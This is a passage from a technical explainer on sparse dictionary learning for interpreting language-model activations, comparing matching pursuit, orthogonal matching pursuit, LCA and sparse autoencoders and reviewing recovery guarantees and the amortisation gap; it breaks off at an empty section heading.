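For the three-atom dictionary, the worst direction lies halfway between (0, 1) and (−1, 0), where c is 0.71, so each pick removes at least half of the squared residual. The guarantee is much weaker in a large space. With 2,304 perpendicular atoms in 2,304 dimensions, c² is 1/2,304, so a pick may remove only that fraction of the squared residual. The bound alone therefore guarantees very little for a language model, although extra atoms improve the coverage and real activation vectors are presumably easier than the worst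 case.

### Refitting the coefficients

The new residual is perpendicular to the latest atom, but not necessarily to the earlier ones. Suppose the dictionary has only φ₁ and φ₃, and the input is (1, 1). MP picks φ₃ first, which leaves a residual of length 0.2. It then picks φ₁, which leaves 0.16. This residual still overlaps with φ₃, so MP picks φ₃ again, which leaves 0.128. MP keeps alternating between the two atoms, and each pick after the first multiplies the residual's length by 0.8, the overlap between the atoms. The residual never reaches zero, even though these two atoms can rebuild any vector in the plane exactly.

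Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad (1993), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, used a two-atom case like this one to motivate a refinement. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) selects atoms by the same rule, but after each pick it recalculates the coefficients of all the atoms chosen so far. If S is the set of chosen atoms, OMP finds the coefficients that minimise

‖x − Σ₍ⱼ∈S₎ zⱼφⱼ‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares fit, and it leaves a residual perpendicular to every atom in S, so OMP never selects the same atom twice. With a finite dictionary, it finishes in at most as many steps as there are atoms, and in the two-atom case it finishes in two.

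Refitting adds computation to each pick, but it can reduce the number of picks enough to lower the total. Pati and colleagues compared the algorithms on two signals with a dictionary of 351 wavelets, which are short wave-like patterns. On the first signal, OMP needed far fewer picks but still took three to eight times as much computation as MP to reach the same error. The second signal was a combination of three atoms. OMP found it in three picks, while MP took about 20 times as much computation. Which algorithm takes less computation also depends on the number of active atoms, because each pick enlarges OMP's least-squares problem. Yu, He and Cheng (2024), in *Fast Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Exact Recovery and Sparse Approximation*, proposed a faster way to refit and a new selection rule that needs fewer picks.

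### When the first pick is wrong

With all three atoms available again and an input of (1, 1), the sum of φ₁ and φ₂, the scores are 1, 1 and 1.4. Matching pursuit selects φ₃, although it was the only atom not used to make the input, because it is more similar to the sum than either φ₁ or φ₂ is.

MP gives φ₃ a coefficient of 1.4, which leaves a residual of (−0.12, 0.16). The scores of φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ on this residual are −0.12, 0.16 and 0, so MP picks φ₂ next and gives it a coefficient of 0.16 instead of its true value of 1. The residual is now (−0.12, 0). MP removes it with a third pick, giving φ₁ a coefficient of −0.12 instead of its true value of 1. The reconstruction is then exact, even though all three coefficients are wrong.

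OMP picks the same first two features and then refits their coefficients, which gives 1.25 for φ₃ and 0.25 for φ₂. This code rebuilds (1, 1) exactly, so OMP stops with the wrong pair. The code has the same L0 and error as the true code, so neither measure could reveal the mistake.

LCA also settles on the wrong pair of atoms, even though it can deactivate atoms it has already activated. After 5τ with λ at 0.1, all three atoms are active, with coefficients of 0.31, 0.46 and 0.76. But the sum of the coefficients is smaller for the wrong pair, so the network keeps moving activity to φ₃, and after about 24τ it drops φ₁, which was in the input. It settles at 1.1875 for φ₃ and 0.1875 for φ₂. Tropp's *Greed is Good* proves that both OMP and the ‖z‖₁ penalty find the right atoms under a condition that this example doesn't meet, because φ₃ overlaps too much with the other two atoms.

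Stopping early can make this mistake look like a success. After one pick, φ₃ accounts for 98% of the squared length of the input. If matching pursuit is set to stop once the error is at most 2% of the squared length, it would stop there and return a code with one atom, which is sparser than the true code and contains neither of the true atoms.

MP has no step that removes an atom from the code. It can reduce an atom's coefficient by picking the atom again with the opposite sign, but only when that is the best single move. OMP is more likely to correct a mistake. If it eventually picks all the true atoms, the chosen atoms are linearly independent, and there is no noise, the refit gives the mistaken atoms a coefficient of zero. That doesn't help in the example, because the wrong pair already fits perfectly and OMP stops there.

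Sturm and colleagues studied such corrections in recordings. When a sound begins abruptly, the first atom matching pursuit picks may extend into the silence before it, and later atoms then cancel the excess. They measured how strongly each new atom interferes with the reconstruction so far, either by adding to it or by cancelling part of it. Over ten test signals, including speech, violin, drums and white noise, this interference totaled between 36% and 50% of the signal's energy with their basic dictionary. A researcher who read such a code from a language model as a list of the concepts present would also count atoms that are active only to correct earlier picks.

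Choosing atoms one at a time causes some of these failures but not all of them. In *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001) ran MP on a signal made of two tones with nearly the same frequency. MP first picked a frequency between the two, then made a long series of alternating corrections. Basis pursuit, which minimises ‖z‖₁ among all codes that rebuild the signal exactly, found both tones. Considering all the atoms together helped in that case. But for the input (1, 1), basis pursuit would choose the same wrong pair as OMP, because that pair's coefficients have the smaller sum.

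Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) can also pick the wrong atoms, even with refitting. Chen and colleagues describe a dictionary of 1,024 atoms and a signal that mixes ten of them equally. Each of the other 1,014 atoms contains a small amount of the whole mixture. With the signal scaled to length one, its dot product is 0.45 with each of these other atoms and only 0.32 with each of the ten true atoms. OMP therefore picks all 1,014 wrong atoms before any true one. Chen and colleagues admit that such examples are somewhat artificial, but OMP picks the wrong atoms here for the same reason that φ₃ is picked.

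The harm from choosing features greedily depends on how much of the input each choice explains. *Learning Active Basis Models by EM-Type Algorithms* (2011) notes that matching pursuit is the same procedure as forward selection in statistics, which adds explanatory variables to a regression one at a time. The paper argues that forward selection can be too greedy in general, but is less so for images because each small wavelet explains only a little of the picture. By that reasoning, the risk in a language model is highest where one atom resembles a frequent combination of features and can account for most of an activation vector.

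### Three kinds of competition

This table shows how the selection rules of TopK and MP differ on the two inputs. Each method may use two atoms, and TopK scores atoms by plain dot products. The codes list the coefficients of φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ in order.

| Method | What the scores measure | Can an active atom drop out? | Code for (0.8, 0.6) | Code for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Match with the whole input, ranked once | No | (0.8, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1.4) or (0, 1, 1.4) |
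| MP | Match with the residual, ranked again after each pick | No | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0.16, 1.4) |
| LCA, λ = 0.1 | Match with what the other active atoms leave, updated continuously | Yes | (0, 0, 0.9) | (0, 0.1875, 1.1875) |

For the first input, TopK selects φ₁ as its second feature, even though φ₃ alone reconstructs the input exactly. MP selects no second feature because the residual after φ₃ is zero.

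MP is also stricter than LCA about duplicate atoms. If the dictionary contains φ₃ twice, LCA divides the activity equally between the copies, as the last section showed. MP gives one copy the full coefficient, and the subtraction reduces the other copy's score to zero. Similarly, if two near-duplicate atoms have an overlap of 0.95 and the input is one of them, MP picks only that one. But if noise makes MP pick the wrong atom first, MP keeps it, whereas LCA can still shift its activity to the better match.

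### Turning the algorithm into an encoder

MP needs a dictionary to choose from. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built the matching pursuit sparse autoencoder (MP-SAE) to learn the dictionary and the selection together, partly with hierarchical features in mind. They unrolled the algorithm, writing its repetitions as successive layers of a neural network. Each layer receives a residual, picks an atom, subtracts that atom's contribution and passes on the rest. All the layers share one dictionary, and the final code is the sum of their picks.

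*Learned Greedy Method (LGM)* (2020) had already turned several greedy pursuit algorithms into network layers. One of them begins each layer by finding the group of atoms that best match the residual. Choosing several atoms at once takes fewer rounds, but atoms in the same group don't suppress one another when they are chosen, so each group has the same weakness as TopK on a smaller scale.

MP-SAE trains by ordinary gradient descent on the reconstruction error. It needs no penalty on the coefficients, since the number of picks already limits L0. The gradient passes back through the dot products and subtractions of every layer, but not through the choice of atom, because a tiny change to an atom usually doesn't change which one is picked. As in LCA, each input updates only the atoms picked for it.

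MP-SAE ties its weights, so the encoder scores the residual with the same atoms that the decoder uses to rebuild the vector. A standard SAE has a separate matrix for each job, so MP-SAE has about half as many parameters for the same number of atoms. Tying also makes the Pythagoras argument hold, because subtraction removes an atom's whole match only if the scoring direction and the atom are the same. However, without separate encoder weights to adjust, MP-SAE can reduce interference only through subtraction.

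The published algorithm differs from classical MP in that it picks the atom with the largest dot product, not the largest absolute value. The most recently picked atom always has a score of zero, so from the second pick on, the winning score is never negative. This suits features that are either present or absent, but the search can stall. For the input (1, 1), MP-SAE with these three atoms would pick φ₃ and φ₂ and then stall at the residual (−0.12, 0), because no atom has a positive dot product with it. Costa and colleagues cite Mallat and Zhang's theorem that the reconstruction converges to the best one the dictionary allows, but the theorem assumes the absolute-value rule. Stalls should be rare in a large dictionary whose atoms point in many directions.

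Matching pursuit also needs a stopping rule. The simplest is to pick a fixed number of features for every input, and Costa and colleagues used ten for images of handwritten digits. The companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), used a variable number in its tests on synthetic data. There the encoder stopped once the length of the residual fell below 0.05 or the support no longer changed. The second condition prevents an endless loop when the dictionary cannot reduce the residual any further. A variable number lets simple inputs have short codes, but L0 then depends on an error threshold, and the right threshold depends on the scale of the activation vectors.

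Even if an MP-SAE is trained with a fixed number of picks, a researcher can use fewer or more afterward, because each additional pick either reduces the error or leaves it the same. TopK SAEs lack this guarantee. *From Flat to Hierarchical* found that a TopK SAE's error can rise when it keeps more atoms than it did in training, probably because its decoder has adapted to sums of exactly the number used in training.

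Like MP, MP-SAE doesn't refit the coefficients of earlier picks, so a new pick can leave the residual no longer perpendicular to them. In the example, the residual is perpendicular to φ₃ after the first pick, but its dot product with φ₃ is −0.096 after the second. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that in trained models the residual is still often nearly perpendicular to all the earlier picks. Training seems to produce dictionaries in which the atoms that MP picks together overlap little, which would make OMP's refit less necessary.

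### What each pick costs

Scoring the residual against every atom takes as much computation as a complete encoding in a standard SAE, about 38 million multiplications with 2,304 dimensions and 16,384 atoms. An MP-SAE repeats this scoring for every pick, so making 100 picks for one activation vector takes nearly 4 billion multiplications. The picks also have to happen in order, since each depends on the residual left by the one before. A graphics processor can therefore work on many vectors in parallel, but it cannot make the picks for one vector in parallel.

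An update in LCA or ISTA takes about as much compute as a round of MP, because all three methods compare a residual with the whole dictionary. MP runs one round for each atom it picks, while LCA and ISTA repeat their updates until the code converges. MP may well need the least compute of the three for a code with a few dozen active atoms, but its advantage shrinks as L0 grows.

Pati and colleagues note that the dot products for each pick can be calculated from the previous ones, using the same formula that describes the competition between atoms. With a stored table of all the overlaps between atoms, each pick needs only one multiplication per atom, or 16,384 instead of 38 million. The table for this dictionary has 268 million entries and fits on a single processor, but a dictionary of 524,288 atoms would need 275 billion entries. The table also goes out of date whenever the atoms change,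 so this method is much easier to use when analysing a model with a finished dictionary than during training.

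## When does theory guarantee that the right features are found?

For the input (1, 1), matching pursuit, OMP and LCA all activated φ₃, although the input was the sum of φ₁ and φ₂. Signal-processing theory gives conditions that rule out such mistakes. The conditions limit how much the atoms overlap and how many can be active at once, and they assume that a sparse sum of atoms produced the input.

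The theory covers both the problem of finding the code for each vector when the dictionary is known and the problem of finding the dictionary as well. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, call these code-level and dictionary identifiability, where "identifiable" means that the data allow only one answer. Their simulations suggest that the second problem is much harder. FISTA recovered the codes with an MCC of at least 0.95 when given the true dictionary, even with 10,000 true features. When they also had to learn the dictionary, the MCC fell as the number of features grew, to about 0.3 at 10,000.

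### When does a vector have only one sparse code?

Suppose two different codes, z and z′, each use at most k atoms and reconstruct the same vector. Then Φ(z − z′) = 0, and since z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, some set of at most 2k atoms must be linearly dependent. If the dictionary contains no such set, each vector has at most one code that uses k or fewer atoms.

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of atoms that form a linearly dependent set. David Donoho and Michael Elad published a proof in 2003 that all codes with k atoms are unique exactly when k is less than half the spark.

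In the three-atom dictionary, any two atoms are independent, but φ₃ = 0.8φ₁ + 0.6φ₂, so the spark is 3. Uniqueness therefore holds only for k < 1.5, meaning one active atom. With two active atoms, φ₁ + φ₂ and 0.25φ₂ + 1.25φ₃ give the same vector, and no algorithm can determine from that vector alone which pair produced it.

Any M + 1 vectors in M dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most M + 1. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so codes could be unique with up to 1,152 active atoms. Almost every dictionary with randomly drawn atoms reaches this maximum, but a single duplicate atom lowers the spark to 2. The spark also doesn't account for noise. Two nearly identical atoms count as independent, even though a tiny error in the vector is enough to mistake one for the other. Computing the spark is NP-hard, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*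 (2025) notes, so nobody can check it for a large learned dictionary.

If coefficients cannot be negative, codes are sometimes unique beyond this limit. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) represents red, green and blue as three directions in a plane, 120° apart. A dark red with a red coefficient of 1/3 has the same vector as a salmon pink with coefficients of 1, 2/3 and 2/3. But if at most two of the three colours can be active, every vector has only one code, because each pair covers a different third of the plane. Our three-atom dictionary has the same spark, but φ₃ lies between φ₁ and φ₂, so the regions that the pairs cover overlap, and requiring non-negative coefficients does not make codes unique.

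### When do greedy selection and the sparsity penalty succeed?

Even a unique code may be hard to find. The coherence of a dictionary, written μ, gives a simple test. It is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms, so it is 0 if all atoms are perpendicular and 1 if two atoms are identical or opposite. Tropp's guarantee for OMP and basis pursuit holds whenever the number of active atoms k satisfies

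k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

Basis pursuit minimises ‖z‖₁ without allowing any error, and the codes of LCA, ISTA and FISTA approach its codes as λ goes to zero.

For OMP, the bound follows from comparing scores. Scale the vector so that its largest coefficient is 1. The atom with that coefficient starts from a score of 1, and each of the other k − 1 active atoms can take away at most μ, so its score is at least 1 − (k − 1)μ. An inactive atom receives at most μ from each of the k active atoms, so its score is at most kμ. An active atom therefore wins the first round if

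1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ

which rearranges to the bound above. The residual is then still a sum of the same k atoms, so the argument applies again to the next pick. Since OMP never repeats a pick, it has found all k atoms and their exact coefficients after k rounds. Plain matching pursuit also picks only active atoms under this condition.

For basis pursuit, Tropp used a condition on the set S of active atoms. Take an inactive atom ψ, approximate it as closely as possible by a weighted sum of the active atoms, and add up the absolute values of the weights. The exact recovery condition requires this total to be below 1 for every inactive atom:

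max over ψ of ‖Φ_S⁺ψ‖₁ < 1

Here Φ_S⁺ψ lists the least-squares weights for approximating ψ with the active atoms. Suppose another code rebuilds the vector using some inactive atoms. We can replace each inactive atom with its least-squares approximation. The approximation errors cancel because they are perpendicular to the active atoms, while the vector lies in their span. The new code therefore still rebuilds the vector, but each unit of weight on an inactive atom has been replaced by weights on active atoms whose absolute values sum to less than one. The other code therefore had a larger ‖z‖₁ than the true code.

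When φ₁ and φ₂ are active, the weights for φ₃ are 0.8 and 0.6. Their sum is 1.4, so the condition fails, which is why the penalty prefers the wrong pair for (1, 1). With one active atom, the only weight is an overlap of at most 0.8, so the condition holds. The coherence bound also guarantees recovery only for one active atom, because μ = 0.8 requires k to be below 1.125.

The choice of algorithm matters most when the condition fails, because one algorithm may still find the right code where another doesn't. Suppose the input is aφ₁ + bφ₂ with a and b positive. OMP finds this pair if a is more than three times b, or if b is more than twice a, because it then picks the stronger atom over φ₃ in the first round. Basis pursuit never finds it, since exchanging some of φ₁ and φ₂ for φ₃ always lowers the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

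Coherence is a crude measure because it depends only on the two atoms that overlap most. Tropp's cumulative coherence, μ₁(k), is the largest total overlap between one atom and any k others, and recovery is also guaranteed when μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1. In one of Tropp's examples, a dictionary of decaying pulses, the overlap between two pulses falls by a factor of five with each step between them. The dictionary's coherence of 0.2 guarantees recovery for two active pulses, but its cumulative coherence guarantees recovery for any finite number. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) derives a design constraint under which a sparse autoencoder's dictionary satisfies the cumulative condition.

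### How far does the guarantee reach at real scale?

With more atoms than dimensions, the coherence can't be zero. The Welch bound gives the lowest value that K atoms in M dimensions could have:

μ ≥ √((K − M) / (M(K − 1)))

For 32,768 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the lowest possible coherence is 0.0201, at which even the closest pair of atoms would be almost 89° apart. Putting this value into Tropp's bound gives k < 25.4, so the guarantee covers at most 25 active atoms. Sparse autoencoders of this size often use 85 to 265.

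A different dictionary size would hardly change this result. As the number of atoms grows, the Welch bound approaches 1/√M, which is 1/48 here, and the guarantee drops only to 24 active atoms. The guarantee improves slowly as the activation vectors gain dimensions. To cover 100 active atoms with a dictionary of 32,768, they would need about 18,000 dimensions.

Learned dictionaries are less evenly spread than this ideal, in which every pair of atoms overlaps by the same amount. A single pair with a cosine similarity of 0.5 reduces the guarantee to one active atom. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites earlier work that found many nearly opposite atoms in trained SAEs, which puts the coherence close to 1. This high coherence probably overstates the problem for codes without negative coefficients, because an atom and its opposite then explain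 different vectors, whereas one of them would be redundant if negative coefficients were allowed.

The Welch calculation shows where one guarantee ends, but the algorithms may keep working well beyond that point. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the limits of a proof based on coherence do not limit every recovery method. The proof assumes the worst case, in which all the interference adds up. Suppose that 100 atoms are active with coefficients of 1, and that each overlaps with the same inactive atom by 0.02 in absolute value. In the worst case, the inactive atom's score is 2, twice the coefficient of an active atom. If the signs of the overlaps are random, most of the interference cancels, and a typical score is about √100 × 0.02 = 0.2.

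Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved recovery guarantees for features that are either present or absent and a readout with a single ReLU step. Recovery works for every possible set of active features up to a size on the order of √M. If each feature is active independently at random and the atoms are spread evenly enough, recovery succeeds with high probability for up to the order of M/log K active features. The logarithm is needed because one of the many inactive atoms may receive much more interference than is typical.

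### What do random dictionaries add?

The restricted isometry property (RIP) describes how well a dictionary keeps sparse codes apart. A dictionary has this property at level s, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Φz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most s nonzero coefficients. Here ‖z‖ is the ordinary length of z, so the dictionary nearly preserves the length of sparse codes when δ is small.

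Setting s = 2k guarantees a unique code with at most k atoms if δ is below 1. The difference between two such codes has at most 2k nonzero entries, and the dictionary cannot map it to zero unless the codes are the same, so different codes give different vectors. Unlike spark, the property also bounds how different the vectors are, which matters when there is noise. If δ is small enough, basis pursuit finds the right code.

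In the three-atom dictionary, δ is 0.8 for codes with two nonzero coefficients. The worst case is the code (1, 0, −1), which has a squared length of 2 but produces a vector, φ₁ − φ₃, with a squared length of 0.4. For codes with three nonzero coefficients, no δ below 1 is possible, because (0.8, 0.6, −1) produces the zero vector.

Dictionaries with random entries very probably have the property once M is on the order of k ln(K/k). The number of dimensions needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to k, whereas a guarantee based on coherence requires growth with k². In an example from Barin-Pacela and colleagues, 100 of a million concepts are active at once. With the constant in the formula left out, about 920 dimensions would be enough, compared with roughly 20,000 for a single linear readout.

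The same formula gives about 510 dimensions for 85 active atoms out of 32,768, and about 1,280 for 265, both well below the layer's 2,304. But the constant in the formula can change the conclusion. In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, recovery improved sharply at around twice k ln(K/k) dimensions. By that rule, 85 active atoms would need about 1,010 dimensions and 265 would need about 2,550, so the layer would be large enough for the first code but not for the second.

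The dictionary is random here, and once it has the property, the guarantee covers every sufficiently sparse code, including those in which related atoms are active together. But the result doesn't establish whether a particular dictionary has the property, and checking every combination of 2k atoms is impossible at this scale.

Nelson and colleagues therefore check only combinations that occur in the data. Their approximate version of the property combines the supports of two observed codes and requires the dictionary to nearly preserve the length of codes on the combined set. They report that dictionaries learned in practice meet this condition, which makes the codes nearly "identifiable", their term for separate training runs producing the same atoms and codes. Recovering true features consistently requires this agreement, but two runs can also agree because they share the same bias. The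 supports in the test also come from the SAE's encoder, so the test cannot reveal features that the encoder always misses.

They also proved that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. For some dictionaries, any continuous encoder that meets a given error limit has an alternative that meets the same limit but activates different atoms on some inputs. Comparing only the atoms of two SAEs can therefore miss differences in when their features are active.

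### When can the dictionary be recovered?

Without a sparsity requirement, the activations don't determine a unique dictionary, because we could multiply the dictionary by any invertible matrix, apply the inverse to the codes and get the same activation vectors. Sparsity can rule out all of these changes except reordering the atoms and rescaling them (for example, doubling an atom and halving its coefficient), which don't matter for interpretation.

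*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves that two conditions are enough to identify the true dictionary. The dictionary must have a spark above 2k, so that the codes are unique, and the data must include enough vectors from every possible support. Any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs all the data exactly, with at most k active atoms per vector, is then the same as the true one up to the order and scale of its atoms.

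The proof uses the fact that all vectors with the same support lie in one subspace. With two active atoms per vector, each pair of atoms spans a plane. The plane of atoms 1 and 2 meets the plane of atoms 1 and 3 in a line along atom 1. With enough data in every plane, any other dictionary that fits the data with two atoms per vector must produce the same planes, and therefore the same lines. If atoms 1 and 2 were always active together, the data would determine only the plane they span, and any two different directions in that plane would fit equally well.

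The result applies to every learning method. If its conditions hold, LCA, an MP-SAE and a one-pass SAE must all find the same features, provided that each reconstructs the data exactly with at most k atoms. The choice of method could then affect only whether training succeeds. The theorem doesn't cover that, and Hillar and Sommer note that learning algorithms have no general guarantee of converging to the right answer.

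One version of the theorem requires k + 1 randomly drawn vectors for each possible support. With 32,768 atoms, that comes to 1.6 billion vectors for k = 2 active atoms, 23 trillion for k = 3 and more than 10³⁹ for k = 10. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE on 8 billion vectors. The theorem's requirement is sufficient but may be far more than necessary, since experiments cited by Hillar and Sommer recovered dictionaries from less data.

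Hillar and Sommer also warn against judging a dictionary only by whether its atoms look meaningful. They describe earlier work in which researchers used a random matrix to compress image patches to half their original size, then trained a dictionary on the result. The learned atoms looked like noise, but the researchers recovered the familiar edge-like patterns when they correlated the codes with the original patches. For a language model, this is a reason to study the inputs that activate an atom as well as the atom's direction.

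Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, needed far less data but proved a weaker result. They studied when the true dictionary is a local minimum of the total ‖z‖₁ over the data. If it is, small changes to the atoms increase this total, and an algorithm that starts close enough can find the true atoms. In their model, each coefficient is nonzero with probability p, independently of the others, so some vectors can have many active atoms. They proved that about a constant times K log K vectors are typically enough if the atoms do not overlap too much.

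Their guarantee covers only dictionaries with as many atoms as dimensions, so it excludes superposition. It requires that, for every atom, the square root of the sum of its squared overlaps with the other atoms stays below about 1 − p. With 32,768 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, this quantity is at least 3.6 for some atom, so no dictionary of that size can meet the condition. *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) extended the approach to dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions, but it also shows only that the right dictionary is a local minimum. The learning problem can have several local minima, so a method that starts far from the right dictionary may still settle on a wrong one.

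Results for sparse autoencoders also depend on strong assumptions. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* describes a proof that a TopK SAE's features are unique if the SAE has exactly k active atoms and no reconstruction error, but real SAEs do have reconstruction error. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived a closed-form solution for SAEs and found that they generally don't fully recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. Sparsity also mattered in the classical dictionary learning simulations in *Complete or Sparse* (2026), where the MCC was about 0.86 with one active feature per input and declined notably as more became active.

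### Do language-model activations meet the assumptions?

Training shapes a language model's feature directions, so they are unlikely to behave like random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that high coherence is probably unavoidable in language models because their internal structure is complicated and their features are correlated. If even two atoms have an overlap of 0.95, δ is at least 0.95 and the theorem no longer guarantees recovery of every sparse code, though codes that use neither atom might still be recoverable. Shi and colleagues point out that a good dictionary doesn't have to be random, but for any other dictionary someone has to check that it has the property the theorem needs.

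Researchers can also change the model to fit the theory. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work that fine-tunes a language model together with its SAE while pushing the SAE's atoms towards right angles with each other. This lowers the coherence and makes the features easier to identify, but they are the fine-tuned model's features, and the original model may have represented the same information differently.

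Features in text are also far from independent. For example, a passage about Paris will often mention France. If features that occur together also point in similar directions, their interference adds up instead of cancelling, and the optimistic estimate for random supports no longer applies.

Dependence also makes the dictionary harder to identify. For each atom, Nelson and colleagues require pairs of supports that have only that atom in common. Suppose a feature for golden retrievers is active only when a feature for dogs is. Any two supports that contain the retriever feature also share the dog feature, which violates the condition. If the two coefficients keep a fixed ratio whenever both features are active, a single merged atom can replace both and make the code sparser than the true one.

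Exact sparsity is also unrealistic. Tropp shows that the set of vectors that are exact sums of fewer than M atoms has zero volume, so even slight random noise almost always makes an exactly sparse code impossible. A weaker guarantee applies to vectors without an exactly sparse code: if μ₁(k) is at most 1/3, OMP's error with k atoms is at most √(1 + 6k) times the smallest error possible with k atoms. For the ideal dictionary with coherence 0.0201, this guarantee holds for up to 16 active atoms, but with 16 the bound allows an error nearly ten times the minimum. Even a small error would not show that OMP had picked the right atoms.

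Finally, the theorem of Hillar and Sommer assumes that we know the number of atoms and a limit on how many are active. Both are unknown for a real language model, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues note. Even the true dictionary can't rebuild the data if the limit is too low, while a limit that is too high can let different dictionaries rebuild it exactly. In the two-dimensional example, any two independent directions could rebuild every vector if two atoms were allowed to be active. Researchers usually choose both numbers before training, so a dictionary could be the only exact solution for those choices and still not match the features that produced the data.

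## How much is lost when a one-pass encoder replaces competition?

The amortisation gap is the difference between the sparse code that a trained encoder predicts and the best code that a search could find for the same input and dictionary. Statisticians call inference amortised when a model does most of the computation once, during training, and reuses what it learned for every new input. The one-pass encoder of a sparse autoencoder works this way, while LCA, FISTA and matching pursuit run a new search for each input.

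An encoder can miss the best code because its formula is too simple to compute it, or because it learned patterns from its training data that don't hold elsewhere. Wrong atoms in the dictionary can cause similar errors, but those errors aren't part of the amortisation gap, since a search would use the same atoms.

### What one weighted sum cannot compute

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a standard SAE encoder cannot recover every sparse code exactly, even when the codes are unique. Their theorem applies when there are more atoms than dimensions and any two atoms can be active together.

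To see why, suppose that the dictionary Φ is correct, that all coefficients are non-negative and that some ReLU encoder is perfect. The activation vector is x = Φz, so before the ReLU the encoder's outputs are

W_E x = W_E Φz = Az

where A is a table with K rows and K columns. Its entry Aᵢⱼ is the amount that atom j adds to output i when atom j has coefficient 1.

When only atom i is active, output i must equal zᵢ, so Aᵢᵢ = 1. When atom j is also active, output i becomes zᵢ + Aᵢⱼzⱼ, which must still equal zᵢ, so Aᵢⱼ = 0. If Aᵢⱼ were negative, output i would still be correct while atom i is inactive, because the ReLU would set it to zero, but it would be too small when both atoms are active.

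The same argument applies to every pair, so A must have ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, which means it passes on all K coefficients unchanged. But the encoder's only input is the M numbers in x, and no linear map can recover K independent numbers from M of them when K is larger than M, so a perfect encoder is impossible. Adding an offset to each output doesn't help, because output i has to equal zᵢ at every strength.

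In the last section's colour example, every vector has a unique code, yet a ReLU encoder still fails. Any two of the three directions in the plane have a dot product of −0.5. Suppose red has coefficient 1 and green has 0.4. The dot-product scores are then 0.8 for red, −0.1 for green and −0.7 for blue, so a ReLU encoder that uses these scores returns 0.8 for red instead of 1, and 0 for green instead of 0.4.

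LCA with a threshold near zero recovers both red and green. Because the two directions have a negative overlap, red's activity raises green's potential from −0.1 to 0.4, and green's activity raises red's from 0.8 to 1. Different encoder weights could fix this input but not every input. For green and blue to have no effect on red's encoder output, red's weights would have to be perpendicular to both directions, and the only such vector in the plane is zero.

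The theorem rules out an encoder that is exactly right for every code, but it doesn't give the size of the typical error. O'Neill and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had proved that ReLU autoencoders can recover most randomly drawn codes if the encoder starts close to the true dictionary. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved a guarantee for a single ReLU step that is also compatible with the theorem, because it concerns features that are only present or absent. The theorem doesn't apply to encoders with several layers or repeated updates.

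### Explaining away with one projection

Researchers often need to know only whether a feature is active, not its exact strength. Vafaii and colleagues proved a similar limit for this task. In their model, each feature is on or off independently of the others, and the activation vector is the sum of the active atoms plus random noise. Suppose atom i overlaps with another atom and isn't parallel to it. Then no weights w, offset b and function f satisfy

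f(w · x + b) = p(zᵢ = 1 | x)

for every activation vector x. The right-hand side is the exact probability that feature i is active, given x. Since f can be any function of one number, replacing the ReLU with a better activation function wouldn't help.

The proof looks at the log-odds of a feature, log(p/(1 − p)). With two atoms, the log-odds of feature 1 rise fastest in the direction

φ₁ + Δ(x)φ₂

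where

Δ(x) = p(z₂ = 1 | z₁ = 1, x) − p(z₂ = 1 | z₁ = 0, x)

Δ is the amount of explaining away. If the two atoms overlap positively, the presence of feature 1 makes feature 2 less likely, so Δ is negative. Δ is close to zero when feature 2 is clearly present or absent given x, and then only the match with φ₁ matters. When feature 2 is uncertain, Δ is further from zero, and a match with φ₂ counts against feature 1. The direction therefore changes with x. A function of w · x + b can change only along w, so it cannot equal the true probability everywhere.

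Two overlapping atoms in a space of 2,304 dimensions are enough to produce this result, so it doesn't require more atoms than dimensions. Without noise, a fixed linear correction could separate them, but with noise the best correction depends on how certain it is that the other feature is active.

Vafaii and colleagues calculated probabilities for their example of rain, a sprinkler and a wet roof, with a prior probability of 0.1 for each cause. If the lawn is wet and the roof is halfway between its usual dry and wet readings, rain and the sprinkler each have a probability of 0.29. If the roof is fully wet and the lawn reading stays the same, the sprinkler's probability falls to 0.03. The best single-projection encoder they could fit gave the sprinkler 0.14 in the first case and 0.06 in the second, so it responded too weakly to the roof. Their iterative method, BeFOND, gave 0.23 and 0.02,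 which is much closer but still inexact because it treats the two probabilities as independent.

They also proved that this kind of iterative inference is more accurate on average than any single-projection encoder, but the proof requires the atoms to be weak relative to the noise. If all atoms have the same length and outnumber the dimensions, that length must be less than twice the noise's standard deviation. With stronger atoms, the iterations may settle on one of several competing explanations.

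The proposition covers ReLU SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs, which set every output below a learned threshold to zero. It doesn't cover TopK SAEs, because whether TopK keeps an output depends on all the other outputs. But each output that TopK keeps is still a single weighted sum, so the argument about the table A still rules out exact coefficients. In the colour example, a TopK encoder that keeps two dot-product scores would pick red and green, the right pair, but give them 0.8 and −0.1 instead of 1 and 0.4.

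### How large is the gap on synthetic data?

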